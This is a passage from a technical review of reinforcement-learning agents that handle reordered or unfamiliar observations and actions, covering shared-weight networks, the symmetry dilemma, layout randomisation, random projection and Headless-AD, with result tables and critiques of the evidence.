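Pedersen and Risi also extended the model to handle renumbered actions. They replaced the last layers with one recurrent output unit per action, and these units share their weights too. On CartPole, evolution consistently found solutions but took longer. The resulting agent did well with any action numbering that stayed fixed for the episode, but it did worse the more often the researchers reshuffled inputs and outputs together.

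Part of that loss is unavoidable, because the agent's next action after each renumbering is effectively random. CartPole has only two actions, which are opposites, so the agent can work out the new numbering from one trial. An agent with many actions might have to try a large share of them.

Unlike the input units, which each receive a different reading, the output units all receive the same message from the integrator. They also share the same weights, so their scores can differ only if their memories differ. Without random noise in their starting memories, they would always give every action the same score.

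### The symmetry dilemma

This follows from equivariance. Swapping two equal entries in a list leaves the list unchanged, so an equivariant function's output must also stay unchanged when the two corresponding outputs are swapped, which means those outputs are equal. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) states the general rule that the output of an equivariant function has at least the symmetry of its input.

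Shared weights let a network accept reordered inputs and new numbers of inputs, but they also push its units towards doing the same thing, and a useful network has to spread different information over its units. Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues (2024) call this tension the symmetry dilemma in *Structurally Flexible Neural Networks*. In the extreme case, a fully connected network whose weights all have the same value is perfectly invariant to input order, but all the units in a layer compute the same number, so extra units add nothing. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) adopts the term and describes such a network as unable to propagate information.

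The usual solution is to give each unit its own memory, as SymLA does. Pedersen and colleagues argue that this may not be enough, because the memories can converge. As a made-up example, suppose two units start with memories of 0.1 and −0.1 and both follow the rule h ← 0.5h + x, with the same input x. The gap between their memories halves at every step, whatever x is, falling from 0.2 to about 0.0002 after ten steps. If the factor were 1.2 instead of 0.5, the gap would grow to about 1.2 over the same ten steps. Training has to find a rule that keeps the memories different and makes those differences useful.

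In a network with several layers, the convergence can reinforce itself. If two connections from the same input become similar, the units they lead to receive similar signals. Those units then send similar signals to the next layer, and the connections that carry them also become more alike.

### Random wiring and several types of unit

Pedersen and colleagues tried to resolve the dilemma with Structurally Flexible Neural Networks (SFNNs). Like SymLA, an SFNN keeps its trained weights frozen during a lifetime and learns by changing the memories of its connections. It differs from SymLA in how much it shares weights and how it connects its units.

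An SFNN has 32 neurons, divided into input, hidden and output neurons. Each neuron's activity and each connection's strength is a list of four numbers. A connection multiplies the sending neuron's activity by its own strength, element by element. The receiving neuron adds up everything that arrives and passes the sum through a small trained layer. A small recurrent network then computes a change to each connection's strength from the activity at both ends and the last reward. This change is scaled by a small learning rate and added to the old strength.

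All input neurons share one trained layer, all hidden neurons share another, and all output neurons share a third. Because the input neurons all have the same weights, no weight is tied to a particular sensor. The connections leaving each type of neuron also have their own learning rule, so no single rule has to work both near the sensors and near the actions. The three types together have only 565 trained weights.

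At the start of every lifetime, the program makes the wiring sparse and random by removing a random half of the possible connections and giving the rest random strengths between −0.1 and 0.1. Hidden neurons therefore receive different combinations of signals from the first step, which makes it harder for them to become identical. Because the wiring changes in every lifetime, evolution cannot adapt the trained weights to a particular pattern, as it could if the irregular wiring were fixed.

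### Three tasks with one set of weights

Pedersen and colleagues evolved a single set of weights for CartPole, Acrobot and MountainCar together. These tasks have four, six and two inputs respectively, and two or three actions. Each candidate had one lifetime of eight episodes per task and could identify the task only from its inputs. Later episodes counted for more, with the eighth counting eight times as much as the first. This rewarded learning and tolerated early exploration. The researchers scaled the score on each task to between 0 and 1 and multiplied the three results.

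They compared the full design with three alternatives, running evolution five times for each:

| Network | Difference from the full design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SFNN | None | Clear progress on all three tasks |
| Single-type SFNN | All neurons and connections share one set of weights | Modest progress |
| Fully connected SFNN | No connections removed | No improvement |
| SymLA | Grid of larger LSTMs with one set of weights | Modest progress |

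The fully connected network had the same trained weights and unit types as the full design and twice as many adaptable connections. Its failure suggests that sparse wiring matters, and this comparison isolates a single change better than the others do. The single-type network's result is harder to interpret because that network also had far fewer trained weights, and Pedersen and colleagues concede that it may have had too few.

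The evolved SFNN usually scored better in later episodes of a lifetime than in earlier ones. Reordering its readings and actions at the start of each lifetime made little difference, even though both had kept one order throughout evolution. As with SymLA, this tolerance of reordering follows largely from the design. The improvement within lifetimes is more informative, because the network starts with random connections and no built-in information about which output neuron triggers which action.

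### How much weight the SymLA comparison can bear

SymLA's poor results do not contradict those of Kirsch and colleagues, who trained it on one control task at a time. Pedersen and colleagues kept SymLA's LSTM size but used a different evolution strategy, CMA-ES, with 128 variations per round instead of 512. They also made SymLA always choose the highest-scoring action instead of drawing one at random, because it had made no progress with random draws in preliminary trials. SymLA had worked with random draws under its original settings, so its failure with them in these trials may be due more to the changed settings than to its architecture.

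SymLA also has roughly 2,600 trained weights, many more than an SFNN, so its search had to cover a much larger space with the same number of variations. But it has much less memory for learning. On CartPole it has eight LSTMs with memories of size 16, while an SFNN has roughly 440 connections with four adaptable numbers each. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that SymLA lacks the capacity to form sufficiently different networks for the three tasks. That would be a shortage of memory, a separate problem from units becoming identical.

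Multiplying the scores may have added to the difficulty. An agent that never gets the car up the hill in MountainCar receives a total of zero, however well it balances the pole. Most agents fail this way at first. In Oller and colleagues' experiment, at most about one in 1,000 random networks with bias terms reached the top. A method stuck on this task might therefore make little progress on any of the others. The comparison shows that the SFNN was the better choice in this set-up, but not which of its features SymLA was missing.

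All three tasks are also small. With more inputs, connections that share a learning rule must distinguish more signals, and Pedersen and colleagues expect the dilemma to become more severe. They also point out that choosing one action out of several forces a distinction between the output neurons, because only one is selected. Tasks that require a continuous command from every output, such as moving a robot's joints, do not force this distinction.

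### Shared weights that still over-specialised

Pedersen and colleagues also evolved an SFNN with the same wiring in every lifetime. It still shared all its weights within each type and started with random connection strengths.

This network scored well with its usual wiring. Its performance fell sharply with new random wiring and remained poor when the researchers also reordered the readings and actions. The standard SFNN performed about equally well in all of these conditions.

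The fixed-wiring network over-specialised even though none of its weights belonged to a particular input position. One input neuron always connected to a certain group of hidden neurons and another to a different group, so evolution could fit the shared rules to that pattern. The first of Pedersen and Risi's conditions should therefore be read broadly, to mean that whatever distinguishes one position from another must vary during training, whether it is a weight, a connection or a starting value.

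The experiment did not test reordered readings with the usual wiring. But moving a reading to another input neuron is equivalent to giving it that neuron's connections, so reordering would probably cause trouble as well. On two of the three tasks, the standard SFNN did slightly better on average when tested with one particular wiring pattern than with fresh random ones, so some patterns seem to be easier to learn with than others.

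### When tolerance to reordering is not enough

A network can meet both conditions and still be fragile in other ways. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* found, in tests on 13 Atari games, that shuffling the list of objects reduced an ordinary multilayer network's performance by 85% to 93% and did not affect the transformer's. Shifting the whole scene on the screen reduced the same transformer's performance by 50% and the multilayer network's by 44%. Describing each object's position relative to the player reduced these losses to about 1% and 5%. The transformer's invariance also did not make it a better player. With ordinary coordinates it scored 0.54 on a scale where 1 is human level, compared with 0.62 for the multilayer network.

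This kind of shuffling is also milder than reordering CartPole's readings. Each object is listed with its type, so the agent can recognise the player or an enemy anywhere in the list without having to work out from experience which is which.

The symmetry dilemma also affects how teams of agents behave. Many methods train one network to control every agent, but Kim, Oh and Kim (2026) note in *Prism* that full sharing often leads all agents to behave alike. Their method shares most of the network's structure but gives each agent its own trained adjustment. This restores variety, but tying some weights to particular agents makes the network less indifferent to their order.

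*Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* shows how this can mislead an evaluation. Thakur and Singhal trained a transformer to steer three agents that had to spread out over three landmarks. Attention alone is equivariant, but they also added learned codes for each agent's identity and place in the list. This is common practice because the codes help agents specialise, but it also makes the policy sensitive to order.

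To counter this, the researchers added a penalty to the training objective:

L_eq = ‖P⁻¹f(PX) − f(X)‖².

Here X lists the agents' inputs, P reorders them, f computes the action scores and P⁻¹ restores the original order. The penalty, weighted by a coefficient λ, is zero if reordering the agents only reorders their scores. It is also zero if the network gives every agent the same scores whatever the agents observe, even though such a policy has learned nothing about coordination.

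The researchers therefore measured how sensitive the agents were to order and how varied their behaviour was. The table gives averages over three training runs. The third column shows how often an agent's preferred action changed when the researchers shuffled the list, and the fourth shows how often all three agents chose the same action.

| Training | Return | Actions changed by shuffling | Steps with identical actions |
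|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −34.7 | 49.8% | 18.7% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | −41.8 | 19.6% | 73.9% |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | −34.1 | 11.2% | 87.8% |
| λ = 0.05 and a bonus for differing actions | −48.2 | 15.0% | 82.6% |

The stronger penalty reduced the effect of shuffling, but much of the gain came from agents taking the same action, which makes their order hardly matter. Rewarding differences between the agents' action probabilities helped only slightly. The problem did not show up in the return, since the policy with 88% identical actions scored about the same as the one without a penalty, though its return varied widely between runs.

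With four agents, a penalty of 0.01 made the policy collapse completely. Every agent chose the same single action at every step, so shuffling had no effect. The paper's text reports the best return for a much weaker penalty, 0.0005, but its table lists −43.1 for that policy and −28.0 for the collapsed one. Another fully collapsed policy, trained with λ = 0.05, scored −82.0. The gap between the two collapsed policies probably depends on which action each repeated, since standing still would lower the return less than moving steadily away from the landmarks.

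A constant action also outscored the four-agent policy trained without a penalty, which had a return of −58.4. This suggests that none of the four-agent policies learned the task well. Each result also comes from a single training run. The figures are good evidence that a policy can have a low permutation error without performing well, but they provide little evidence about how much coordination a properly trained team would lose.

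These results also do not count against equivariant designs in general. The penalty worked against identity codes that remained in the network, and the network could easily satisfy it by making all agents alike. Thakur and Singhal did not test a transformer without those codes. Such a transformer would have been equivariant from the start and needed no penalty.

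## Randomising the layout during training, 2023 to 2026

AttentionNeuron, SymLA and the SFNN tolerate reordering because their designers restricted how the networks use their weights. Another approach is to leave the network unrestricted and give it a different layout in every training episode. A policy that suits only one layout then earns little reward, so an agent with memory may learn to work out which layout it faces.

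One objection to randomising the layout is that there are too many layouts to cover in training. CartPole, with four readings and two actions, has only 4! × 2! = 48, which a training run could cover many times over. Acrobot, with six readings and three actions, has 6! × 3! = 4,320. But the Ant's 28 readings alone can be ordered in about 3 × 10²⁹ ways, and renumbering its eight motors multiplies that by 40,320. A billion training episodes, each with a new order of the readings, would cover about one in 3 × 10²⁰ of the possible reading orders.

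The objection is decisive if the network has to store a separate response for each layout, as Tang and Ha expected of an ordinary network, but it fails if the network can learn a general procedure for identifying channels.

### Shuffling as data augmentation

The simplest form of this training reuses recorded experience with the entries in each observation shuffled. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *API*, discuss it for teams of interchangeable agents. An observation that lists m agents can be ordered in m! ways, so each recorded sample yields m! − 1 more, which is 119 for five agents and about 3.6 million for ten. Earlier researchers had sped up training this way, but Hao and colleagues object that the copies contain no new information and that an order-sensitive network struggles to learn the same value for all of them.

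Their solution includes a small network that sorts the agents into a standard order before an ordinary network processes the list. Because this sorting was sometimes unstable in training, they also built a version that generates the input weights for each agent from that agent's features, then adds up the results. Teams using these designs won every game in almost all the hard scenarios of a StarCraft benchmark.

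Sorting works there because each agent's features always arrive in the same format. CartPole's position and angle are single, unlabelled numbers, so a sorting network would first have to infer which is which.

*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin and Rachelson, 2022) uses a much milder kind of shuffling. During training only, the method swaps neighbouring positions in the last feature map of an image network, each with a set probability, and moves all channels at a position together. A network trained this way on one collection of handwritten digits classified 91.2% of another collection correctly, compared with 81.6% for an unmodified network. The method also improved generalisation to new levels in Procgen games. The swaps teach the network to rely less on exact locations, but each channel keeps its meaning, so the network never has a layout to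 identify.

### Does a network have to see every layout?

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, tested this on image classification. They generated many tasks from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In each task, they multiplied the pixel values of every image by one random matrix and randomly renumbered the ten classes. A transformer received a sequence of labelled images and had to predict the label of the next image. Its weights stayed frozen at test time, so it could learn a new task only from the examples in the sequence.

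The outcome depended on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, the transformer memorised them all and did not improve as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify which training task it was facing, but this did not help on new tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it learned unfamiliar tasks from their examples. The class labels alone can be numbered in 3.6 million ways, so the training tasks covered only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts.

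The table gives the accuracy on the 100th image of a sequence, after 99 labelled examples. Guessing would score about 10%. All the learners except gradient descent had first trained on tasks made from MNIST.

| Learner | MNIST | Fashion MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR10 (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 73.7% | 62.2% | 19.4% |
| Network with shared weights | 79.0% | 68.5% | 24.1% |
| LSTM | 25.4% | 28.1% | 12.1% |
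| Gradient descent | 70.3% | 50.8% | 14.8% |

The network with shared weights, a design by Kirsch and Schmidhuber on which SymLA builds, did best on all three collections. The transformer came close without any built-in symmetry, but the LSTM did much worse on the same tasks, so varied training is not enough for every network. Kirsch and colleagues found that the size of a network's memory predicted its performance better than the number of weights did. A transformer's memory is large because it can look back at the whole sequence.

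The transformer's error barely fell for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. Larger batches shortened this plateau, and more tasks lengthened it. Using one fixed numbering of the classes for part of every batch removed the plateau, and the network still learned the general procedure. This suggests that a designer who randomises layouts should keep one fixed layout for part of the training data.

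The threshold of 8,192 tasks may not apply to reinforcement learning. A classifier receives the correct label for every example, whereas an agent receives a reward only for the action it chose and has to try the other actions to find out what they do.

### Random projection

The random matrices in these tasks replace each reading with a mixture of all the readings, rather than just shuffling them, and the mixture changes between episodes. Kirsch and colleagues had already applied such a random projection to observations in SymLA's transfer test. Lu, Schroecker and colleagues (2023) applied one to both observations and actions in *Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*.

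1. At the start of an episode, the program draws an environment and two random matrices, M_o for observations and M_a for actions.
2. At each step, it multiplies the observation o by M_o. The agent receives o′ = M_o o, together with the last reward and a signal that marks the end of an episode.
3. The agent outputs a list of numbers a, and the program sends a′ = M_a a to the environment.
4. Both matrices stay fixed until the episode ends, and then the program draws new ones.

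The table shows what the agent would receive under four matrices if the observation had only two readings, a cart position of −1 and a pole angle of 0.05.

| Rows of M_o | First input | Second input | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | −1 | 0.05 | None |
| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0.05 | −1 | Swaps the readings |
| (1, 0) and (0, −1) | −1 | −0.05 | Reverses the angle's direction |
| (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) | −0.64 | −0.77 | Mixes the readings |

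In the last row, the first input is 0.6 × (−1) − 0.8 × 0.05 = −0.64. The mixture loses no information, because 0.6 × (−0.64) + 0.8 × (−0.77) recovers the position of −1. An agent that knew the matrix could therefore control the cart as well as before.

A permutation is the special case in which each row and column of the matrix has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Random projection also covers reversed directions, which harmed Malladi and colleagues' walking robots more than reordering did. It does not cover a shifted zero point, because multiplying by a matrix cannot add a constant to a reading.

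Plain shuffling is slightly unfamiliar even to an agent trained on random projections. A matrix with continuously distributed random entries has zero probability of being a permutation, so in training each input carries a mixture of readings instead of the single reading it carries after a shuffle. Lu and colleagues tested their agents on new random projections, not on shuffled channels.

The matrices need not be square, so they can also connect one network to environments of different sizes. For example, a 12-by-5 matrix turns five readings into 12 inputs, and a 12-by-8 matrix does the same for eight readings.

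### One agent for several projected control tasks

An agent that has to identify its channels needs a long memory, and ordinary recurrent networks are slow to train on long sequences. Lu and colleagues used S5, a network whose layers update their memory by x_n = A x_{n−1} + B u_n, where u_n is the input at step n and A and B are matrices of trained weights. Because this update is linear, training can process many steps in parallel. They modified the layer so that its memory can be reset between episodes while still allowing parallel training.

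The researchers first trained agents on a version of CartPole that hides both velocities. Each episode gave the agent 16 trials under the same random projection. S5 outperformed a GRU, a common type of recurrent network, and ran twice as fast. It also improved from trial to trial. When they extended the episodes to 32 trials, S5 kept performing well, but the GRU appeared to have overfitted to 16-trial episodes.

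Next, they trained a single agent on six simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The projections gave it 12 inputs and two outputs in every task. It received no task label, so it had to infer both the task and the projection from experience. S5 again learned faster than an LSTM and reached higher returns. Training took 2 billion steps on 64 of Google's TPU chips. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, so training covered at least 2 million episodes, each with new matrices.

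Lu and colleagues then tested the agent on five other tasks from the suite without changing its weights. It transferred well to some of them but failed on pendulum swing-up, the only task whose observations, actions and rewards were all new. These results come from three training runs. The researchers did not train a comparison agent without projections, so it is unclear how much of the transfer is due to them.

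### Projecting recorded experience

In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary agent with PPO and saved the experience of its successive policies, from poor to good. They then multiplied the recorded observations by one random matrix and the recorded actions by another, leaving the rewards unchanged. Each pair of matrices produces a valid record of how an agent would have learned under a different layout, so one recording can supply any number of layouts without new simulation.

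The researchers trained a transformer on these records to predict each policy's actions from the experience of earlier policies. They used only some of the saved policies, such as every third one, so the transformer learned to improve in larger steps than PPO had taken.

Kirsch and colleagues presented early results showing that their transformer could learn with frozen weights in robotic control environments absent from its training data. The tests included CartPole, Reacher (in which an arm must touch a target) and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner).

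### Projections that share a structure

Most of this work draws each projection independently, but Hayase, Collins and Inoue (2026), in *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, use projections that are related to one another. They start from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The ordinary method pads the observation with zeros to 128 numbers, multiplies it by a random orthogonal matrix, scales it, and cuts the result to the agent's input size.

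Free random projection draws a few base matrices and multiplies them in different orders. With two base matrices A and B, one episode might use ABBABAAB and another ABBABBBA, which share their first five factors. By contrast, multiplying fresh random matrices for every episode would achieve nothing, because the product of independent random rotations is also a random rotation.

The researchers kept the number of possible products at 256 and varied their length. Products of length 1 need 256 base matrices and amount to the ordinary method. Products of length 2, 4 and 8 need 16, 4 and 2 base matrices respectively. The program draws new base matrices each time it collects a batch of experience. The agent's network and the training algorithm stay the same.

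Hayase and colleagues tested the method on five tasks from POPGym, a set of small environments that require memory. They trained one agent on several tasks together, then tested it with frozen weights on a task they had left out. The table gives the results for a GRU, averaged over ten training runs. The peak is the highest average test score at any point in training.

| Left-out task | Ordinary, peak | Free, peak | Ordinary, end of training | Free, end of training |
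|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole without velocities | 2.90 | 4.08 | 2.10 | 3.63 |
| Guess whether the next card is higher | 0.18 | 2.13 | −1.84 | 0.65 |
| Minesweeper | −1.31 | −0.69 | −1.64 | −0.89 |
| Recall the first card's suit | −4.88 | −4.48 | −8.24 | −8.21 |
| Recall the suit from four cards ago | −7.66 | −6.04 | −11.61 | −6.81 |

Free random projection scored higher than the ordinary method in every comparison, but the scores were low. Each episode has 16 trials, and the reward rules imply that an agent choosing suits at random would average −8 in the two recall tasks. By the end of training, both methods were at about chance level in the first recall task. In the second, the ordinary method was well below chance and free random projection was slightly above it. A perfect CartPole episode would total about 16, so the best CartPole score was about a quarter of the maximum.

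The peak scores are also somewhat inflated, because the moment at which each was taken was chosen by test score. Hayase and colleagues chose the length of the products by test score too, which gave their method three chances to score well and the ordinary method one. The choice of length cannot explain the whole advantage, because every length above 1 beat the ordinary method on the four tasks for which they compare lengths. Their method scored lower than the ordinary one on the training tasks.

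Their theoretical explanation concerns the effective dimension of the projected data. They compute a matrix K that measures the similarity between observations, averaged over all pairs of projections. If K has eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_p, the effective dimension is

d_eff = Σ λ_i / (λ_i + γ),

where γ is a positive constant. Large eigenvalues count as almost 1 and small ones as almost 0, so d_eff is roughly the number of directions in which the data vary noticeably. Hayase and colleagues prove that for large matrices, longer products lower it, which may steer the agent towards simpler solutions. But the best length varied from 2 to 8 depending on the task and network, and they concede that a lower effective dimension cannot be the only reason for the improvement.

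The test provides little evidence about reordering because it presents each left-out task in one fixed way, repeating the observation until it fills the agent's input. It measures whether an agent can transfer to a new task, not whether it can handle many layouts of the same task.

### A large agent that does not infer its layout

Random projection makes an agent spend time identifying channels whose meaning the engineer usually knows. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach for an agent with 928 million weights. They trained it on about 710 million recorded steps from 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot hands, driving and heating buildings.

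Each group of tasks with the same observation and action structure has its own encoder and decoder. The encoder is a small network that converts the group's observations, actions and rewards into a standard format for a shared transformer, and the decoder converts the transformer's output into the group's actions. Within a group, the agent receives no task label and must infer the task from experience.

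Polubarov and colleagues tested the agent on 46 tasks it had not seen, giving it 2,500 steps of expert demonstrations for each. On a scale where 0% is the performance of random behaviour and 100% is that of the expert, it scored 102% in driving, 100% in a collection of control problems, 92% in controlling heating and cooling in buildings, and 78% in managing energy for groups of buildings.

These scores do not show that the agent tolerates new layouts, because each unseen task used an encoder trained on the same format. The encoders and decoders are ordinary multilayer networks, so shuffling a group's readings would probably disrupt them as it would any other network with position-specific weights. A robot with a new combination of sensors and motors would need a new encoder and decoder. Training shuffles the steps in the agent's history, which makes the agent insensitive to the order of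 past events but not to the order of the numbers within each observation.

### When random training forces an agent to infer

Randomising something in training does not guarantee that an agent will learn to infer it. One fixed policy may work well enough in every case. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, examine the related problem of environments whose hidden physics varies between episodes. They define predictive headroom as the average improvement in predicting the next state when a predictor learns the hidden parameter θ in addition to the current state s and action a. Formally, it is the mutual information

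I(θ; s′ | s, a),

where s′ is the next state. If headroom is near zero, a predictor gains almost nothing from inferring θ from past experience.

They measured headroom in three simple environments, using 5,000 episodes of random actions in each. In the first, a hidden wind pushes the agent across a grid. In the second, actions fail with a hidden probability. In the third, one of four hidden corners attracts a moving point. The first column shows how much θ would matter over a fixed reference set of states, the second how much it would matter in the states the agent visits, and the third how much of that effect remains after the predictor uses the information about θ in those states.

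| Environment | Reference states | Visited states | Remaining headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Failing actions | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attracting corner | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

Headroom is low in all three environments, but for different reasons. The failure probability never matters much for predicting the next state. The wind and the corner matter a great deal, but the agent's position or velocity soon reveals them. A steady wind, for example, carries the agent towards one side. When the researchers gave the agent a random position and direction every two steps, this evidence disappeared and headroom in the wind environment rose from 0.078 to 0.723.

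Smirnov and colleagues measured prediction and did not train any policies, so their figures do not show how much reward an agent would gain from inferring the layout. Even so, an agent may not need to remember anything about a random layout, for the same two reasons. In MountainCar, the agent can often infer the order from the current readings alone, and in CartPole the order hardly affects the score, as Pedersen and Risi showed with a memoryless network. Training on shuffled CartPole readings therefore does not necessarily produce an agent that identifies its sensors.

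Renumbering CartPole's actions is different because no memoryless policy can work under both numberings. If such a policy picks the correct push with probability p under one numbering, it picks the correct push in the same state with probability 1 − p under the other. When the two numberings are equally common, its average is therefore always 50%. An agent can do better only if it remembers what its earlier actions did.

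An experimenter can check for such learning by keeping the layout fixed and measuring whether the score rises across trials. A policy without memory cannot improve from one trial to the next, because it retains nothing from earlier trials. Lu and colleagues' CartPole agents improved over their 16 trials, which is direct evidence that they used earlier experience.

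## Reordered and unfamiliar actions, 2023 to 2026

Randomising the layout gives an agent a reason to identify both its sensors and its actions, but identifying actions is slower and riskier. The agent receives readings from all its sensors at every step, whatever it does. The Ant, for example, gets 28 new numbers per step from its 28 sensors and can compare them without risk. An agent can learn what an unfamiliar action does only by taking it, and if it chooses from a numbered list, it can take only one action per step.

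Suppose an agent has 50 actions and cannot infer what an action does from its number. If every action has a visible effect, the agent needs 49 trials to identify them all, because the last one follows by elimination. If only one action is useful and the agent can identify it only from the reward, it will try 25.5 actions on average to find it. The agent must repeat these trials each time the actions are renumbered.

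Prior knowledge about the actions reduces the number of trials needed to identify a reordering. CartPole's two actions are opposites, so one trial is enough to tell which is which. In *ActionShift*, Attri measured how much such knowledge helps simulated robot arms that handle cubes. A program between the policy and the robot altered the policy's commands. It could reorder the command channels, reverse or rescale them, delay them, or treat a command as a position to reach instead of a distance to move. An adapter then tried to identify the change and undo it. The table gives the success rates for picking up a cube, with the policy's weights frozen.

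| Adapter | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Trained to identify alterations, makes no test movements | 0% |
| Knows which kinds of alteration can occur, makes test movements | 46% |
| Knows nine candidate interfaces, makes no test movements | 93% |
| Knows nine candidate interfaces, makes six test movements | 99% |
| Knows the interface | 100% |

Adding random test movements to the trained identifier's data raised its accuracy on the channel order from 29% to 52%, but its accuracy on the channels' directions remained at chance and the robot still failed every time. A short list of candidates helped much more. A policy trained by imitating demonstrations also collapsed under the same alterations, so the problem was not specific to reinforcement learning.

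### Algorithm Distillation and the Darkroom

Much of the evidence on renumbered actions concerns Algorithm Distillation (AD), which *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022) introduced. AD first trains an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks separately and saves its whole history on each, from the poor early episodes to the good late ones. A transformer then learns to predict the next action in these histories. Its input spans several episodes, so the correct prediction is often a slightly better action than the earlier ones. After training, the transformer acts in a new task with its weights frozen, takes its own growing history as input, and continues the pattern of improvement.

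AD learned in this way in every environment originally tested, and it needed less experience than the algorithm that produced the histories. That algorithm pooled experience from several parallel copies, while the transformer learned to improve from a single stream. Kirsch and colleagues later combined a very similar method with random projection.

AD's last layer scores each action with a separate set of weights and turns the scores into probabilities. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*, Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2023) tested what this layer does when the actions change. Their main environment was Darkroom, a grid world where the agent observes its own coordinates but not those of the goal square. The agent has to find the goal by moving around and then remember its location.

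Each action in their version is a sequence of three moves, such as "up, up, left". Each move is up, down, left, right or stay, which gives 5³ = 125 actions. If the agent's path crosses the goal, it earns a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Sinii and colleagues picked 50 actions at random for training and kept the other 75 for testing. They also kept some goals out of training. They generated the training histories by running Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, for 200 episodes per environment.

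| Action set at test time | Size | AD |
|---|---|---|
| Training actions, usual numbering | 50 | High success rate |
| Training actions, renumbered | 50 | Worse |
| Unseen actions in place of the training actions | 50 | Worse |
| All unseen actions | 75 | Needs retraining |
| All actions | 125 | Needs retraining |

With its usual actions, AD did as well on new goals as on familiar ones. It had therefore learned to search for a goal and return to it, but it could not apply this skill once the action numbers stood for different movements. Its history contained the information needed to work out the new movements, because it included the coordinates reached after each action.

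Sinii and colleagues then tried a remedy, training AD on shuffled action sets while leaving the data and the network otherwise unchanged. Over five training runs, AD's success rate on renumbered actions was slightly lower than after ordinary training.

### Headless-AD

Their alternative is Headless-AD, named for the missing last layer, or "head". It works as follows.

1. For each batch of training data, the program gives every action a new random vector. The vectors all have length 1 and are orthogonal, so none resembles another.
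2. The transformer's input begins with a list of the vectors of all available actions. The history follows, with each past action represented by its vector.
3. The transformer outputs a vector of its own instead of one score per action.
4. The program compares this output with the vector of every available action. It either picks the most similar one or draws an action at random, with higher probabilities for more similar vectors.

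If g(a) is the vector of action a and â is the transformer's output, the probability of a is

p(a) = exp(â·g(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(â·g(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over the available actions and the constant τ controls how strongly the choice favours the best match. Training minimises −log p(a) for the action that the source algorithm actually took. This is a contrastive loss, because it pulls the output towards the right vector and pushes it away from the others.

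To see why the numbering no longer matters, suppose there are two actions, τ = 1, and the history indicates that the agent should go left.

| | One batch | Another batch |
|---|---|---|
| Vector for "left" | (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Vector for "right" | (0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Transformer's output | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Similarity to "left" and "right" | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Probability of "left" | 0.88 | 0.88 |

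The transformer cannot memorise that (1, 0) means left, because the vector means something else in the next batch. It has to find the vector that moved the agent left in the current history and reproduce it. The vectors stay the same throughout the evaluation, which gives the agent time to learn what each one does. Lu and colleagues had similarly used random projection for continuous actions.

In Darkroom, Headless-AD trained only on the original 50 actions but succeeded about equally often with all five action sets. On the larger sets, it outperformed AD models that Sinii and colleagues had trained from scratch for those sets.

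The result on renumbered actions follows from the design, unlike the results on unseen and additional actions. Those results are weaker than they may appear because many of the 125 sequences have the same outcome. For example, "up, left, stay" and "stay, up, left" both end one square up and one to the left. Away from the walls, the 125 sequences lead to only 25 different squares. With a random split, about 85% of unseen actions end on the same square as at least one training action.

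Sinii and colleagues recognised this problem and ran a harder test. They trained Headless-AD on the 89 of 125 sequences that end zero, one or three squares from the start, and tested it on the other 36, which end two squares away. Its success rate fell slightly but stayed well above that of random behaviour. Headless-AD can therefore use movements that were absent from its training, at least when they resemble familiar ones.

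Sinii and colleagues also trained it on bandits with 4 to 20 arms. In 95% of these, the odd-numbered arms gave higher rewards. When tested on bandits where the even-numbered arms gave higher rewards, it did about as well as Thompson sampling, the standard bandit algorithm that had produced its training data. The random vectors probably explain this, since they do not indicate whether an arm's number is odd or even, so the network could not learn to favour odd arms. Without retraining, it also handled bandits with up to 50 arms, beating AD models trained specifically for those numbers of arms.

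### What each part contributes

Sinii and colleagues tested which parts of their method matter by removing the list of available actions in one experiment and replacing the contrastive loss with a squared error in another. The squared error measures the distance between the output and the correct vector.

| Change | Bandits | Darkroom |
|---|---|---|
| No list of actions | Worse, especially with many arms | Little difference |
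| Squared error | Tries few arms and does not learn | About as good as random behaviour |

Without the list, the agent has no access to an action's vector until it has taken that action. This matters less in Darkroom, where the agent plays many episodes and eventually tries every action.

The squared-error version had a similar final regret to the full model on bandits, so the average score did not reveal that it had failed to learn. Its regret grew in a straight line because it lost about the same amount on each pull. It had settled on a few arms and avoided the losses from exploring the rest. The loss function is one likely cause. If two actions are equally likely to be right, the output with the smallest squared error is the average of their vectors, and the agent always picks whichever action is marginally closer to that average. The contrastive loss produces probabilities, so the agent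 can try both actions.

A space with n dimensions has room for only n orthogonal vectors, so Darkroom's 125 actions need vectors of at least 125 numbers. With more actions than dimensions, some vectors resemble each other, and an output that favors one action also raises the probability of actions with similar vectors. If the two-dimensional example gains a third action with the vector (0.71, 0.71), the output (2, 0) gives "left" a probability of only 0.59 and the new action 0.33. Headless-AD also took longer than AD on the same type of processor (27 hours against 19 for Darkroom), but these times include testing, and Headless-AD underwent more tests.

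### Does the architecture have to enforce invariance?

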